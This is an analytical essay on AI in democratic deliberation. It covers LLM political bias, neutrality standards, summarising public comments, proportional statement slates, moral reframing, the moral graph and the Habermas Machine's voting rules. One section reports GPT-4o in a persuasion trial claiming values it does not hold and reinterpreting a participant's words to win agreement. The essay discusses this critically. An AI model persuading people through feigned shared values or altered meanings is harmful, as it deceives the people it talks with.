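A model that speaks for other people may also let its own leanings through, and how far it leans depends on who measures it and how. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three political questionnaires and found that they clustered strongly in the libertarian left, the region that combines personal freedom with economic redistribution. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues used the moral foundations questionnaire and found that models that weren't assigned a role leaned in no consistent direction. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) offers one way to reconcile such findings: a small overall lean can result from extreme positions on single topics that cancel out.

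Readers' ratings also showed a lean. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all pleased liberals more than conservatives. GPT had the widest gap, at 0.72 against 0.60. Grok's scores were nearly even, at 0.61 and 0.60, but only because liberals liked its answers less than GPT's; conservatives liked them no better. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports much less bias, estimating that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of it. But that share covers everything people ask ChatGPT, including recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of bias in answers to political questions.

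Models also adopt the slant of whoever is asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports tests on ten models with questions that differed only in their contested terms or in a built-in assumption. Replacing one side's terms with the other's moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and changing the assumption moved it by 1.14. Changing the terms alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed models. Telling a model that the user was liberal also made its answers more liberal.

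These experiments measured the models' own stances, but they also suggest a risk for mediation. A supporter of the assisted dying bill who asks a model to explain the opponents' views may get a different account from the one an opponent would get, because the two use different words for the same act. A mediator can easily check for this by making the request in each side's vocabulary and comparing the answers.

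### Maximum equal approval

To say that a model leans, one needs some idea of what a neutral answer would be. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) first rejects the idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind. A model trained to have no effect on opinions would have to hide good evidence, or argue against it, whenever the evidence might persuade somebody. Accuracy alone doesn't make an answer neutral either, because a writer can mislead people using only true facts.

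Stray's alternative, which he calls maximum equal approval, relies on the people who disagree. The best answer to a controversial question is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, provided that the same percentage on each side says so. Suppose a model could give four answers to a question about abortion:

| Answer | Approval on one side | Approval on the other |
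|---|---|---|
| Argues for the first side | 85% | 40% |
| Gives each side's best case | 65% | 65% |
| Gives vague summaries of both | 55% | 55% |
| Refuses to answer | 30% | 30% |

Only the second answer meets the standard. The first is the most popular with its own side, but the two sides approve of it unequally. The last two get equal approval from both sides, but less than the second does. Stray and colleagues' rule is to keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other, and then to choose the one with the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores.

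The 200 test questions came from Reddit, ten on each of 20 issues, and ranged from neutral to openly partisan. Five models each gave a default answer to every question, and GPT 5.4 wrote two one-sided answers and a balanced one. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. It scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, not far below the 0.75 that people gave to answers arguing only for their own side. It came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues.

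Some cases were worse than those averages. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they read the balanced answer instead of one that took their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all. "There are not two sides of this coin," one participant wrote about school vouchers. Other participants found it dehumanising when the AI applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral problem. Someone who believes in human dignity might make the same complaint about a summary that mentions only "wellbeing".

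The standard leaves several questions open, some of which Stray and colleagues raise themselves. One is who counts as a side. They suggest including any position that enough people hold, however implausible it is. On an issue with two sides, approval is also averaged within each side, so the conservative score for an answer about abortion could be high even if the strictest opponents of abortion, who may be a small part of the conservative side, recognised none of their views in it.

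Both sides can also give a text equal approval when it favours one of them. If one side distrusts AI and marks every answer down, equalising the scores requires tilting the text towards that side. This did not happen with the balanced answers, whose average gap was 0.01, but it could happen in a country where trust in AI follows party lines.

Approval also doesn't show that an answer is true. Stray and colleagues expect readers to penalise misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave testing this to future experiments. To the objection that treating unequal parties equally preserves the inequality, they reply that the rule already gives a small side as much say as a large one, that favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. The last reply is the weakest because both sides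 can feel unfairly treated even when one has more power, as landlords do through their ability to evict tenants.

### Summarising a thousand comments

A government consultation or an online forum can produce thousands of comments, which someone has to turn into a document for a minister. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, see summarising these comments as one of the main things AI can do for democracy, because it replaces teams of trained people who would otherwise read, sort and condense them. They also warn that minority views are often scarce both in the text that models learn from and in the summaries they write.

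The first step in summarising a thousand comments on assisted dying is to group them into themes, such as safeguards, suffering, religion and cost to the health service. A comment that says "I'm afraid my mother would feel like a burden, and anyway it's wrong to kill" belongs under two themes, and if the system allows only one, the summary loses half of the comment. Grouping people by their conclusion puts those who would accept the bill with better safeguards under "opposed", together with those who would never accept it. Comments that fit nowhere end up in a theme called "other", which few readers will study.

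The writer then compresses a theme with 200 comments into two or three sentences, keeping the points that recur and dropping the rest, which treats how often a point appears as a measure of how much it matters. "I'd rather we didn't" and "I could never work in a hospital that did this" both become "some respondents opposed the change", and the summary no longer shows that the nurse who made the second comment meant she would resign. Summaries tend to lose reasons before conclusions, since people who share a conclusion often have different reasons for it.

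The summariser also has to choose the order of the themes. The largest usually comes first and the smallest last, after a phrase like "a few respondents also mentioned". A reader in a hurry may stop before reaching the smallest theme, and one who reads on has already seen other issues presented as the main ones.

A language model can do all three steps at once, which makes it harder to trace what was lost, because nobody sees a list of themes to correct or the comments that the model left out.

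### The DeliberationBank study

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured these losses most thoroughly, using DeliberationBank, the dataset in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They collected 300 comments on each of ten questions, with a different sample of Americans for each question. On five questions, people chose between two positions, for example on tariffs, refugees or compulsory vaccination in an epidemic. The other five were open questions, such as how AI had changed people's lives and what they thought of tipping.

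Five models then wrote 750 summaries from varying numbers of comments. Their instructions were to write an overall summary and use percentages instead of absolute numbers. A new group of 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six people assigned to each. Every judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. Judges also compared it with a second summary.

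Zhu and colleagues wanted to score far more summaries than people could read, so they tested whether models could judge them. General-purpose models did this badly. The best averaged about 0.20 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the human judges and 0 means none. The researchers therefore trained a small specialised model, DeliberationJudge, on the human ratings. It reached about 0.48, a large improvement but still only moderate agreement.

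DeliberationJudge scored summaries by 18 models. The best model, GPT-5-Mini, averaged 0.622 across the four qualities, and the worst, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 0.550. One step on the five-point rating scale equals 0.125 in these scores, so GPT-5-Mini averaged about 4 out of 5 and Qwen3-0.6B about 3.4. Scores rose as the models read more comments, up to about 100, then levelled off.

To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new comments on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI in daily life. They asked all participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted those who said yes as the minority. The models then summarised all 1,000 comments on a question at once. Every model represented the minority less well than it represented the other participants. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs (roughly two thirds of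 a rating step) and was about 0.02 on AI in daily life (roughly a sixth of a step). The tariff gap is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger gap on tariffs to the small number of minority comments, which made them easier to overlook.

The direction of the result is convincing because it held for every model, but the size is less certain. People often misjudge what others think, so some of the self-described minority probably held common views, and some people with rare views probably thought they were typical. Such errors would usually make a gap look smaller than it is. However, DeliberationJudge was weakest at ranking models by representativeness, the quality used in the comparison.

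Zhu and colleagues also warn that a summary may depend on the order in which the model reads the comments, but they do not show a consistent effect. Anyone running a consultation can check for this by shuffling the comments and summarising them again.

A lower score for the minority is not necessarily a fault. If 3% of people hold a view, a fair one-page summary will give less space to it than to the view of the other 97%, so the 3% will find less of their view in it. Better models could stop overlooking rare comments, but no model can fit everything onto one page, so somebody has to decide how to use the space.

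### Seventy, twenty-five and five

Suppose a town council wants to build a relief road and receives comments from 100 people. Seventy support the plan because the high street is always jammed, and 25 would prefer a cheaper scheme. The other five object because the route crosses an old burial ground where their relatives lie, and they believe it is wrong to move the dead for the sake of traffic.

If a 100-word summary gives each view space strictly in proportion to the number of people who hold it, the five objectors get five words, enough for "A few raised heritage concerns." That is true in a loose sense, but it would badly mislead the council. The council might offer a plaque, an archaeologist and a budget for careful reburial, which are the usual responses to heritage concerns, and be baffled when the families found the offer insulting.

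A summary that records which objections are non-negotiable might read as follows:

> Seventy of the 100 people support the road, mainly to relieve the high street. Twenty-five want a cheaper scheme and might accept this one if the cost fell. Five say the graves must not be moved for any reason, and compensation would not change their minds. Four of the five would accept a route that avoids the burial ground.

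This version still gives the numbers, which show that the five are a small group. The council also learns that money might win over the twenty-five but not the five, and that a different route would satisfy most of them. Knowing this, it can still decide to build through the burial ground.

The second summary needs information that the comments may not contain. Somebody has to go back and ask all 100 people what, if anything, would make the plan acceptable, including the supporters, because one of the seventy may have lost a child when an ambulance was stuck in traffic and may be no more willing to bargain than the families are. Once people know that absolute objections get their own sentence, more of them will exaggerate and call their objections absolute. Asking about specific alternatives helps, because if someone says "never" and then accepts a discount on their council tax, their objection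 was not absolute.

### Slates of statements

A different solution is to write several statements instead of one text for everyone. Sara Fish and colleagues proposed this in *Generative Social Choice* (2023), which treats summarising as an election. The candidates are all the statements that anyone could write on the subject, and the winners form a slate, a short list in which each statement represents an equal share of the people. The statements may contradict one another. A large enough minority can have its own statement on the slate, whereas systems that write a single joint statement, such as the Habermas Machine, need some way to weigh the minority's views within it.

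Nobody can vote on every possible statement, so a language model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement and writes new statements that as many people as possible in a group would rate highly.

If the model did both jobs perfectly, the method would come with a guarantee. Suppose 100 people are assigned to a slate of five statements, 20 to each, so that any group of at least 20 is large enough to deserve a statement. If everyone in such a group would rate some statement, on the slate or not, at or above a certain level, then at least one of them rates their assigned statement at or above that level too. The guarantee is modest, since it may protect only one member of the group, but ordinary summaries come with no such guarantee.

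Fish and colleagues tried the method on American opinions about abortion. Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life, possibly with exceptions. The pro-life view therefore appears as a distinct position, which a summary like "opinions were mixed" would not show.

The sequel by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), also called *Generative Social Choice*, sets a total number of words for the slate, whereas the original method fixed the number of statements in advance but not their length. A group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people. The procedure first looks for a statement that would get the top rating from enough people for their combined share of the words to cover its length. If it finds one, it adds the statement to the slate and sets aside the people whose shares it used. When it can't find any more, it accepts a slightly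 lower rating and tries again.

The sequel also drops the assumption that the model makes no mistakes. When its predictions are somewhat off, or it misses the best statement, the guarantee weakens in proportion, so a group has to be larger, or its members worse served, before it has a valid complaint. Boehmer and colleagues built a working version, PROSE, with GPT-4o and tested it on drug reviews and an online discussion about improving a city. It beat four simpler methods on both user satisfaction and proportionality. The guarantee still depends on how well a model predicts what people will think of a statement, and such predictions can fail, as the experiment with conservative news readers showed.

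In the relief road case, a slate of five statements would not represent the families, because each statement stands for 20 people and the families number only five. A budget of 200 words would help, because 5% of the people would control 5% of the words. That gives the families ten words, enough for "Graves must not be moved, whatever the route would save." The majority would still get most of the space, which Boehmer and colleagues consider essential. They argue that a slate giving equal room to nine people and to one who disagrees with them would be highly misleading.

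That rule is right for a report on how opinion divides, but a mediator can't use it to learn how firmly people hold their views, because a rating measures only how well a statement expresses what someone thinks. A grieving daughter and a mildly sentimental neighbour might both give top marks to "the graves should stay where they are". Someone would still have to ask them what they would do if the council offered to pay for a reburial.

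## Rewriting an argument in the other side's moral terms

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience holds, whatever the speaker's own reasons for supporting it. Unlike a summary, which explains opponents' views, it is meant to change the audience's own views. The principle predates the term. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) credits the philosopher Chaïm Perelman with the view that arguments persuade by starting from values, and rankings of values, that the audience already accepts.

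Suppose a campaigner wants a carbon tax because rich countries caused most of the warming and the world's poorest people will suffer most from it. The audience is a group of voters who care most about loyalty to their country. Reframing the argument for them takes three steps:

1. Identify the audience's values. The campaigner can ask the voters, give them a questionnaire or guess from their politics.
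2. Find a route from one of those values to the same conclusion. If the country imports much of its fuel, a tax that cuts fuel use will make it less dependent on foreign governments.
3. Rewrite the argument along that route, in words the audience would use.

The result might be:

> Every year we send billions abroad for fuel, some of it to governments that wish us harm. A carbon tax would help this country stand on its own feet.

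The second step is the hardest because there may be no honest way to do it. In Norway, for example, the same argument would be false because the country exports oil and gas.

The modern method comes from Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who tried it on environmental messages in 2013 and on a wider range of issues in 2015. In the later experiments, reported by Stanford News (2015), conservatives responded better to an argument for same-sex marriage that called gay couples proud and patriotic Americans than to one about fairness and equality. Liberals became more supportive of high military spending after reading that the armed forces help disadvantaged people escape poverty. The clearest effects were about 0.4 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

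People rarely argue like this unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked supporters of a policy to write a message to win over its opponents, fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values. Most people could recognise a reframed argument as more persuasive when they saw it next to an ordinary one, so the main difficulty seems to be thinking of one, which a language model can do in seconds.

### From the Moral Debater to GPT-4o

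Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022) built an early automated version, described in *The Moral Debater*, on IBM's debating system, Project Debater. The user chooses a topic, a side and the moral values to appeal to. The system then searches 400 million news articles for sentences on the topic and labels the moral foundations used in each. It discards sentences that use none, or that use one the user didn't choose, and arranges the remaining claims and evidence into a short speech. The system could therefore only reuse reasons already published, whereas current language models can write new ones.

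Three liberals and three conservatives ranked the system's arguments on ten issues. Both groups gave the best average rank to arguments based on care and fairness, and the worst to arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity, which conservatives weight more heavily than liberals do. Six judges are too few to establish much. The system also had difficulty producing the conservative arguments. Two of the researchers marked the moral passages by hand and found that about two thirds of those in the "conservative" arguments appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, no larger a share than in arguments with no moral target.

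A much larger study suggests that the judges' preference for care was no accident. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) report three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people, in which most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Conservatives may value purity more than liberals do and still value compassion above purity. Matching the message to a person's actual top value modestly increased concern about climate change, support for climate policy and belief that action can help, across the political spectrum. Wrongly assuming someone's top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

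In *Green and Good?*, a preregistered experiment with 715 American adults, climate messages that matched people's moral foundations did not increase support for policy, and people rated mismatched messages as less effective. In both studies mismatching did harm, but the results differ on whether matching helps. Mismatching is a particular problem for language models. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found that models playing conservatives gave answers about moral priorities that differed from those of real conservatives, so a model that knows only a voter's party is likely to choose the stereotyped frame.

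Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) asked each person about their moral values instead of guessing them from party. Their preregistered trial, *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tested whether conversations with GPT-4o could increase support for transgender rights. In November 2024, American adults filled in a moral foundations questionnaire, and the researchers then randomly assigned 1,430 of them to a conversation and 1,447 to none. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to act as an expert persuader, draw out and affirm the person's values, and argue from the foundations that mattered most to that person. Conversations lasted about six exchanges.

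Support rose by between 0.09 and 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure and the statistical adjustments. Warmth towards transgender people rose by four or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. A week later, that gain was under two points after adjustment, and the increase in willingness to take actions such as signing a petition had almost disappeared. The increase in agreement with statements about legal rights seemed to fade less, but more than half the participants had dropped out by then, and the trial could no longer reliably distinguish that effect from zero.

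The trial doesn't show that the moral matching mattered. The comparison group had no conversation, so the gains could have come from any friendly, well-informed chat. Crabtree and colleagues found that people whose conversations matched their values more closely changed more in the short term, but they call this evidence suggestive. Another possible explanation is that cooperative participants both tell the model more about their values and are easier to persuade.

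*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* describes three experiments, with between 1,015 and 2,151 participants each, on messages opposing crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. Moral arguments persuaded people but also made them see the issue in more moral terms, which could make them less willing to compromise. Non-moral arguments also persuaded people, but made them see the issue in less moral terms. This side effect of moral arguments should concern mediators, even if campaigners may not mind it.

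### Whether reframing is translation

Reframing keeps the speaker's conclusion but replaces the reason. A voter won over by the fuel argument knows the campaigner wants a carbon tax but not why, and would probably be wrong about what else the campaigner wants. The voter might expect the campaigner to oppose cheap imported solar panels and support a new gas field at home, and would be surprised to be asked to pay for flood defences in Bangladesh. The reframed argument therefore fails the test that hearers should be able to predict the speaker's views on new cases. Because its purpose is to win agreement, it also fails the test that a translation shouldn't imply the hearer ought to agree.

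Agreement reached this way can also be lost if circumstances change. If the country discovered its own gas, the voter would have less reason to support the tax, while the campaigner's reason would be as strong as before.

A reframed argument can include ideas that the speaker rejects. Feinberg and Willer's purity argument for universal health insurance was that more uninsured people meant more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. Someone who supports universal insurance because they believe health care is a human right might be appalled to have this presented as their view, since it treats the uninsured as a source of contamination.

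Rewriting an argument can also misrepresent the hearer's values. In one of the sample conversations that Crabtree and colleagues print, a person says they believe in traditional values and natural roles, probably meaning the roles of men and women. GPT-4o agrees that traditional values like respect and integrity are fundamental, then mentions cultures that gave people outside the two usual gender categories special roles as healers or spiritual guides. It keeps the word "traditional" but changes what it refers to, much as a mediator changes a speaker's meaning by writing "wellbeing" for "dignity".

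Reframing can still be useful, because people who support a tax for different reasons can vote for it together. But it is a mistake to present the reframed argument as what the other side believes. Voters who think climate campaigners are mainly worried about foreign fuel are wrong about them, even if they now agree about the tax.

### The sincerity objection

Another objection is that reframing is dishonest, because it offers people reasons that the speaker doesn't believe. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) examined how people feel about doing this. They asked 249 American liberals concerned about the environment to imagine running a workshop for a more conservative group in their area. Participants chose between two opening messages of similar length and content, one using liberal language about poor communities and greedy corporations and the other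 using conservative language about patriotic duty.

Seventy-three percent of participants chose the conservative message, mostly because they thought it would work better, but they felt slightly worse about it than about the liberal one. On a five-point scale of positive feelings, such as being sincere and comfortable with themselves, they rated their own choice 3.09 and the liberal message 3.27. Their ratings for feeling dishonest, impure or disgusted with themselves were close to the minimum for both messages. Choosing the conservative message therefore compromised their sense of integrity only slightly, though the workshop was imaginary and had no audience to question them. The conservative message troubled the minority who chose the liberal one more, and one of them wrote that it "felt too disingenuous".

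The written comments also show that people can reframe an argument in their audience's terms without understanding that audience. One participant chose the patriotic message because they believed conservatives don't care about poor communities and "most likely applaud the suffering of those they disagree with". Reinero and colleagues' finding that most conservatives put care and compassion first suggests this belief was badly wrong.

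The usual reply to the objection is that people can sincerely hold several reasons for one conclusion. The campaigner may worry about Bangladesh and also dislike paying hostile governments for fuel. Mentioning the second reason to voters who share it is ordinary tact, like recommending a restaurant to one friend for the food and to another for the price. A participant in Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's study made the same point about the patriotic message: "While I'm not conservative, it doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either."

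This reply works only if the speaker really accepts the second reason and would admit to the first if asked. John Rawls allowed people to argue from beliefs they don't share, which he called reasoning from conjecture, as long as they were open about it. The campaigner could say, "I support the tax because of what warming will do to poor countries. You may care more about our dependence on foreign fuel, and the tax would reduce that too." The voters would then know the campaigner's own reason and have one of their own. This version might persuade fewer people, and the experiments above didn't test it.

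The reply is harder to apply to a language model. In another conversation from the transgender rights trial, GPT-4o used the phrase "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", and its instructions allowed it to simulate personal stories. A human canvasser who said such things without holding the values or having had the experiences would be lying. Whatever a model's inner states may be, the person hears a claim to shared values that nobody in the conversation can back up. Alshomary and colleagues argue that a persuasive system should tell people how it uses information about their morals. They say their long-term aim is to show both sides a wider range of arguments, not to use people's morals to convince them.

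### The moral graph

The opposite approach is to ask people about the value behind their own position and leave the position aside. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed a method for this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted to know which values a chatbot should follow when users ask difficult questions, and tried the method on 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

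Participants picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, who asked what she should do. Another was from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third was from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and that matters to them for its own sake. When someone is choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend, whether it allows an intimate conversation reflects a value, while whether it is open is merely practical. GPT-4 interviewed the participants to find such criteria. If someone gave a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. Criteria from the abortion interviews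 included whether ChatGPT could help the girl find people with more life experience and whether it could encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda.

To compare the values on the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about an imaginary person who moves from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person had become wiser. A new value counts as wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it against other concerns. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They then ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used for web pages, which scores a value highly if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values.

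The results look like a success. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place on the graph, even if others had judged a different value wiser. The arrows formed only one small loop, so the group's judgements rarely went round in a circle. Klingefjord and colleagues left out about 4% of conflicts because they couldn't find a value that reconciled the two sides.

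They were also pleased that the process seemed to give weight to experience. The most common value among women who said they had had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy", and it rose towards the top of the PageRank scores as more people took part. But this way of identifying experts leaves out women who would on principle never consider an abortion, including any who had faced an unwanted pregnancy and kept the child.

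When they published, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a larger graph, and did not yet know whether users would prefer it.

### Shared values or a different question

People who disagree about abortion rarely agree this much. One possible explanation, which Klingefjord and colleagues favour, is that they share more values than their slogans suggest. The cards give this view some support because they are more specific than words like "freedom". "Honesty", for example, became several cards, including one about qualifying claims to fit the evidence and another about speaking in a way that feels authentic. People whose first answers sounded ideological were also just as likely as others to say that the process had captured what they cared about.

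Some of the agreement may come from cards broad enough to fit almost anything. When participants saw cards from all three questions, they chose those written for their own question 38.2% of the time and those written for other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It could also mean that a card written for the homework question contains too little about abortion for anyone to object to it. The result is harder to interpret because the software had already selected cards that resembled each participant's own value.

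The stories may have added to the agreement. The researchers designed them to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by giving other participants a story about someone moving in the opposite direction. If they called that person wiser too, the votes would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' values.

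The biggest reason for caution is that the participants said how a chatbot should advise a girl in a difficult situation, but never had to settle whether abortion is wrong or should be legal. People who want opposite laws can agree that the chatbot should be kind to her and help her think.

One interview shows how the original disagreement can disappear. A participant began by saying that life is sacred to God and that the girl would be committing murder. GPT-4 asked about her own experience, and she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", instructed ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considered a false religion. GPT-4 reassured her twice that the card concerned only her own values. Her last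 answer was "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked her and ended the interview.

Her first statement was about what happens to the fetus and applied to every woman, whatever her religion, whereas the card is about helping believers live by their faith. It therefore fails the test that a translation should keep what a value forbids, and she had already rejected part of the card. The highest-ranked religious card, "Faith-anchored personal growth", goes further by asking ChatGPT to consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and their own conscience. A girl whose conscience permitted an abortion could find support in that card, which is the opposite of what the participant wanted. Klingefjord and colleagues say the change reduced ideology, but it also removed her moral claim.

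The agreement seems to be partly real and partly a product of the method. Many Americans probably do share values about how to treat a frightened person who asks for advice. Abstract wording explains some of the rest, but the change of subject probably matters more, since even a very specific card about listening to the girl would not address the fetus. Researchers could separate real agreement from the method's effect by asking people what ChatGPT should say if she asks directly whether abortion is wrong. If people who had endorsed the same card gave opposite answers, they had agreed only about the manner of the advice.

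The interview is more useful to a mediator than the ranking because the mediator can learn what a person values without guessing from their party, as the climate experiments did when they backfired. But the mediator would have to keep the person's objections on the card. This participant's card might have read, "Abortion kills a child, and that is wrong whatever the mother believes."

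## Writing one statement that a divided group will endorse

A values card describes one person, but committees, juries and citizens' assemblies need a text that all their members can accept. A short text written for this purpose is called a group statement. The best-known AI system for writing group statements is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas. Their 2024 *Science* paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

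The system looks for common ground, meaning propositions that all parties accept for the purpose at hand, even if their reasons differ. Both sides of the assisted dying debate might accept "palliative care needs more money", some because they hope fewer people would then ask to die and others because they want the dying to have a real choice.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The groups usually had five members, who never spoke to one another. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, they and the system went through these steps:

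1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by that member's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to get several statements.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
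6. Each member privately criticises the favourite. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, the members rank those, and everyone then chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

One question took about 15 minutes. Mediators call this method, in which they see each party privately before making a proposal, caucus mediation.

The simulated election distinguishes the system from a chatbot asked for a compromise. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, reports that when the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the election mattered most for winning endorsement.

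Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, which the researchers had trained further on statements and rankings from earlier participants. After that training, Chinchilla did better at the task than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only instructions. Today's models would probably write better drafts than either. But any system that drafts several statements needs a rule for choosing between them, and choosing that rule is still difficult with a better model.

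### An invented election

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The method then compares the strength of the chains of victories. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which is useful when a model can produce dozens of variants.

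Suppose five people discuss assisted dying, and the system has drafted three statements:

- A: "Parliament should allow assisted dying for adults with less than six months to live."
- B: "Doctors should never help a patient to die."
- V: "Everyone deserves dignity and compassion at the end of life."

Two members rank them A > V > B, two rank them B > V > A, and the fifth, who is undecided about the law, ranks them V > A > B. V beats A by three votes to two because B's supporters and the undecided member prefer it. It beats B by the same margin because A's supporters and the undecided member prefer it. The vague statement therefore wins, although only one person put it first.

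If the undecided member decides to support the law, three people rank the statements A > V > B and two rank them B > V > A. A beats both rivals by three to two, so the group's statement supports the law even though two of the five members rank that statement last. A rule that protects the least satisfied member would still choose V, because nobody ranks it last.

Some rules use scores instead of rankings. If each member gives 10 points to their first choice, 5 to their second and 1 to their last, the results for the group of three against two are as follows:

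| Rule | A | V | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze method | beats V and B | beats B | beats neither | A |
| Highest total score | 32 | 25 | 23 | A |
| Highest product of scores | 1,000 | 3,125 | 100 | V |
| Highest minimum score | 1 | 5 | 1 | V |

If everyone liked V a little more and gave it 7 points, it would win on total score too, with 35.

The three scoring rules belong to one family. Write *u*ᵢ for the score that member *i* gives a statement, and choose the statement with the highest value of

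*W* = Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α).

When α is 0, the formula adds up the scores. When α is 1, it adds up their logarithms, which gives the same winner as multiplying the scores. As α grows further, the lowest score counts for more and more, until it alone decides the result. In the example, the winner changes from A to V when α passes about 0.6. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), DeepMind researchers described the Habermas Machine's predecessor, which predicted each person's agreement as a score and used this family of rules. The paper's main results use α = 0, and an appendix covers multiplication and the rule that protects the worst-off member, which the philosopher John Rawls favoured.

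Nobody can work out the right α from the five people's opinions. A designer who chooses α, even by accepting the software's default, is deciding how far a majority may override a minority, and people with different values disagree about that too.

Tessler and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that adding up scores is risky because it assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, and because members can gain by exaggerating. Rankings avoid both problems but leave out how strongly people feel. Someone who ranks B > V > A may believe that a doctor who helps a patient to die commits a grave wrong, or may just slightly prefer the present law. The Schulze method treats the two alike, so it turns a prohibition into an ordinary preference, as the word "wellbeing" did to "dignity". Protecting the least satisfied member has the opposite fault, because it gives anyone who is stubborn,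 or pretends to be, something close to a veto.

V is also less neutral than it looks, because it leaves the law unchanged, which is what B's supporters want. It can win everyone's approval because some members take "dignity" to mean a worth that nobody can lose, while others take it to mean control over one's own death.

The system might have beaten all three statements with a better draft, such as D: "We disagree about whether the law should change, but we all want good palliative care in every part of the country." D is specific about both the agreement and the disagreement. A voting rule can only choose among the drafts it receives, and the 2024 system had no special mechanism for varying them beyond rejecting exact duplicates. Better models can reduce this limit, but in the group of three against two, A's supporters might still rank A above D and win.

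### Later systems

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, describe a system designed to protect the least satisfied member as it writes the statement, rather than through a vote on finished drafts. The system represents each member with a language model that has been given that member's opinion, and estimates how likely each model would be to write a given sentence. It then searches, a few words at a time, for the text whose lowest likelihood under any of these models is as high as possible.

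On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, the best version averaged 2.87 on a measure of how badly the statement fits the worst-served member, where lower is better. The original Habermas Machine averaged 15.69. The gap is weak evidence of what people would prefer, because no people rated the statements. The search also optimised the same measure used in the comparison. The stand-ins ran on Meta's Llama, which may assign low probability to Chinchilla's prose because of its style, as Blair and Larson partly acknowledge. When they checked the stand-ins against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, the match was fairly weak, though it improved when the model was given more of what each person had written.

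Blair and Larson also show how to replace the single statement with a lottery. The probabilities should be set so that no subgroup could do better for its members by using only its proportional share of the probability. In the example, suppose each camp gives its first choice 1 point, V half a point and its last choice 0. Drawing A with a probability of 60% and B with 40% then meets the condition. The lottery avoids vagueness and gives the minority its proportional share, but few people would accept drawing lots over assisted dying. Blair and Larson suggest treating the output of their methods as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

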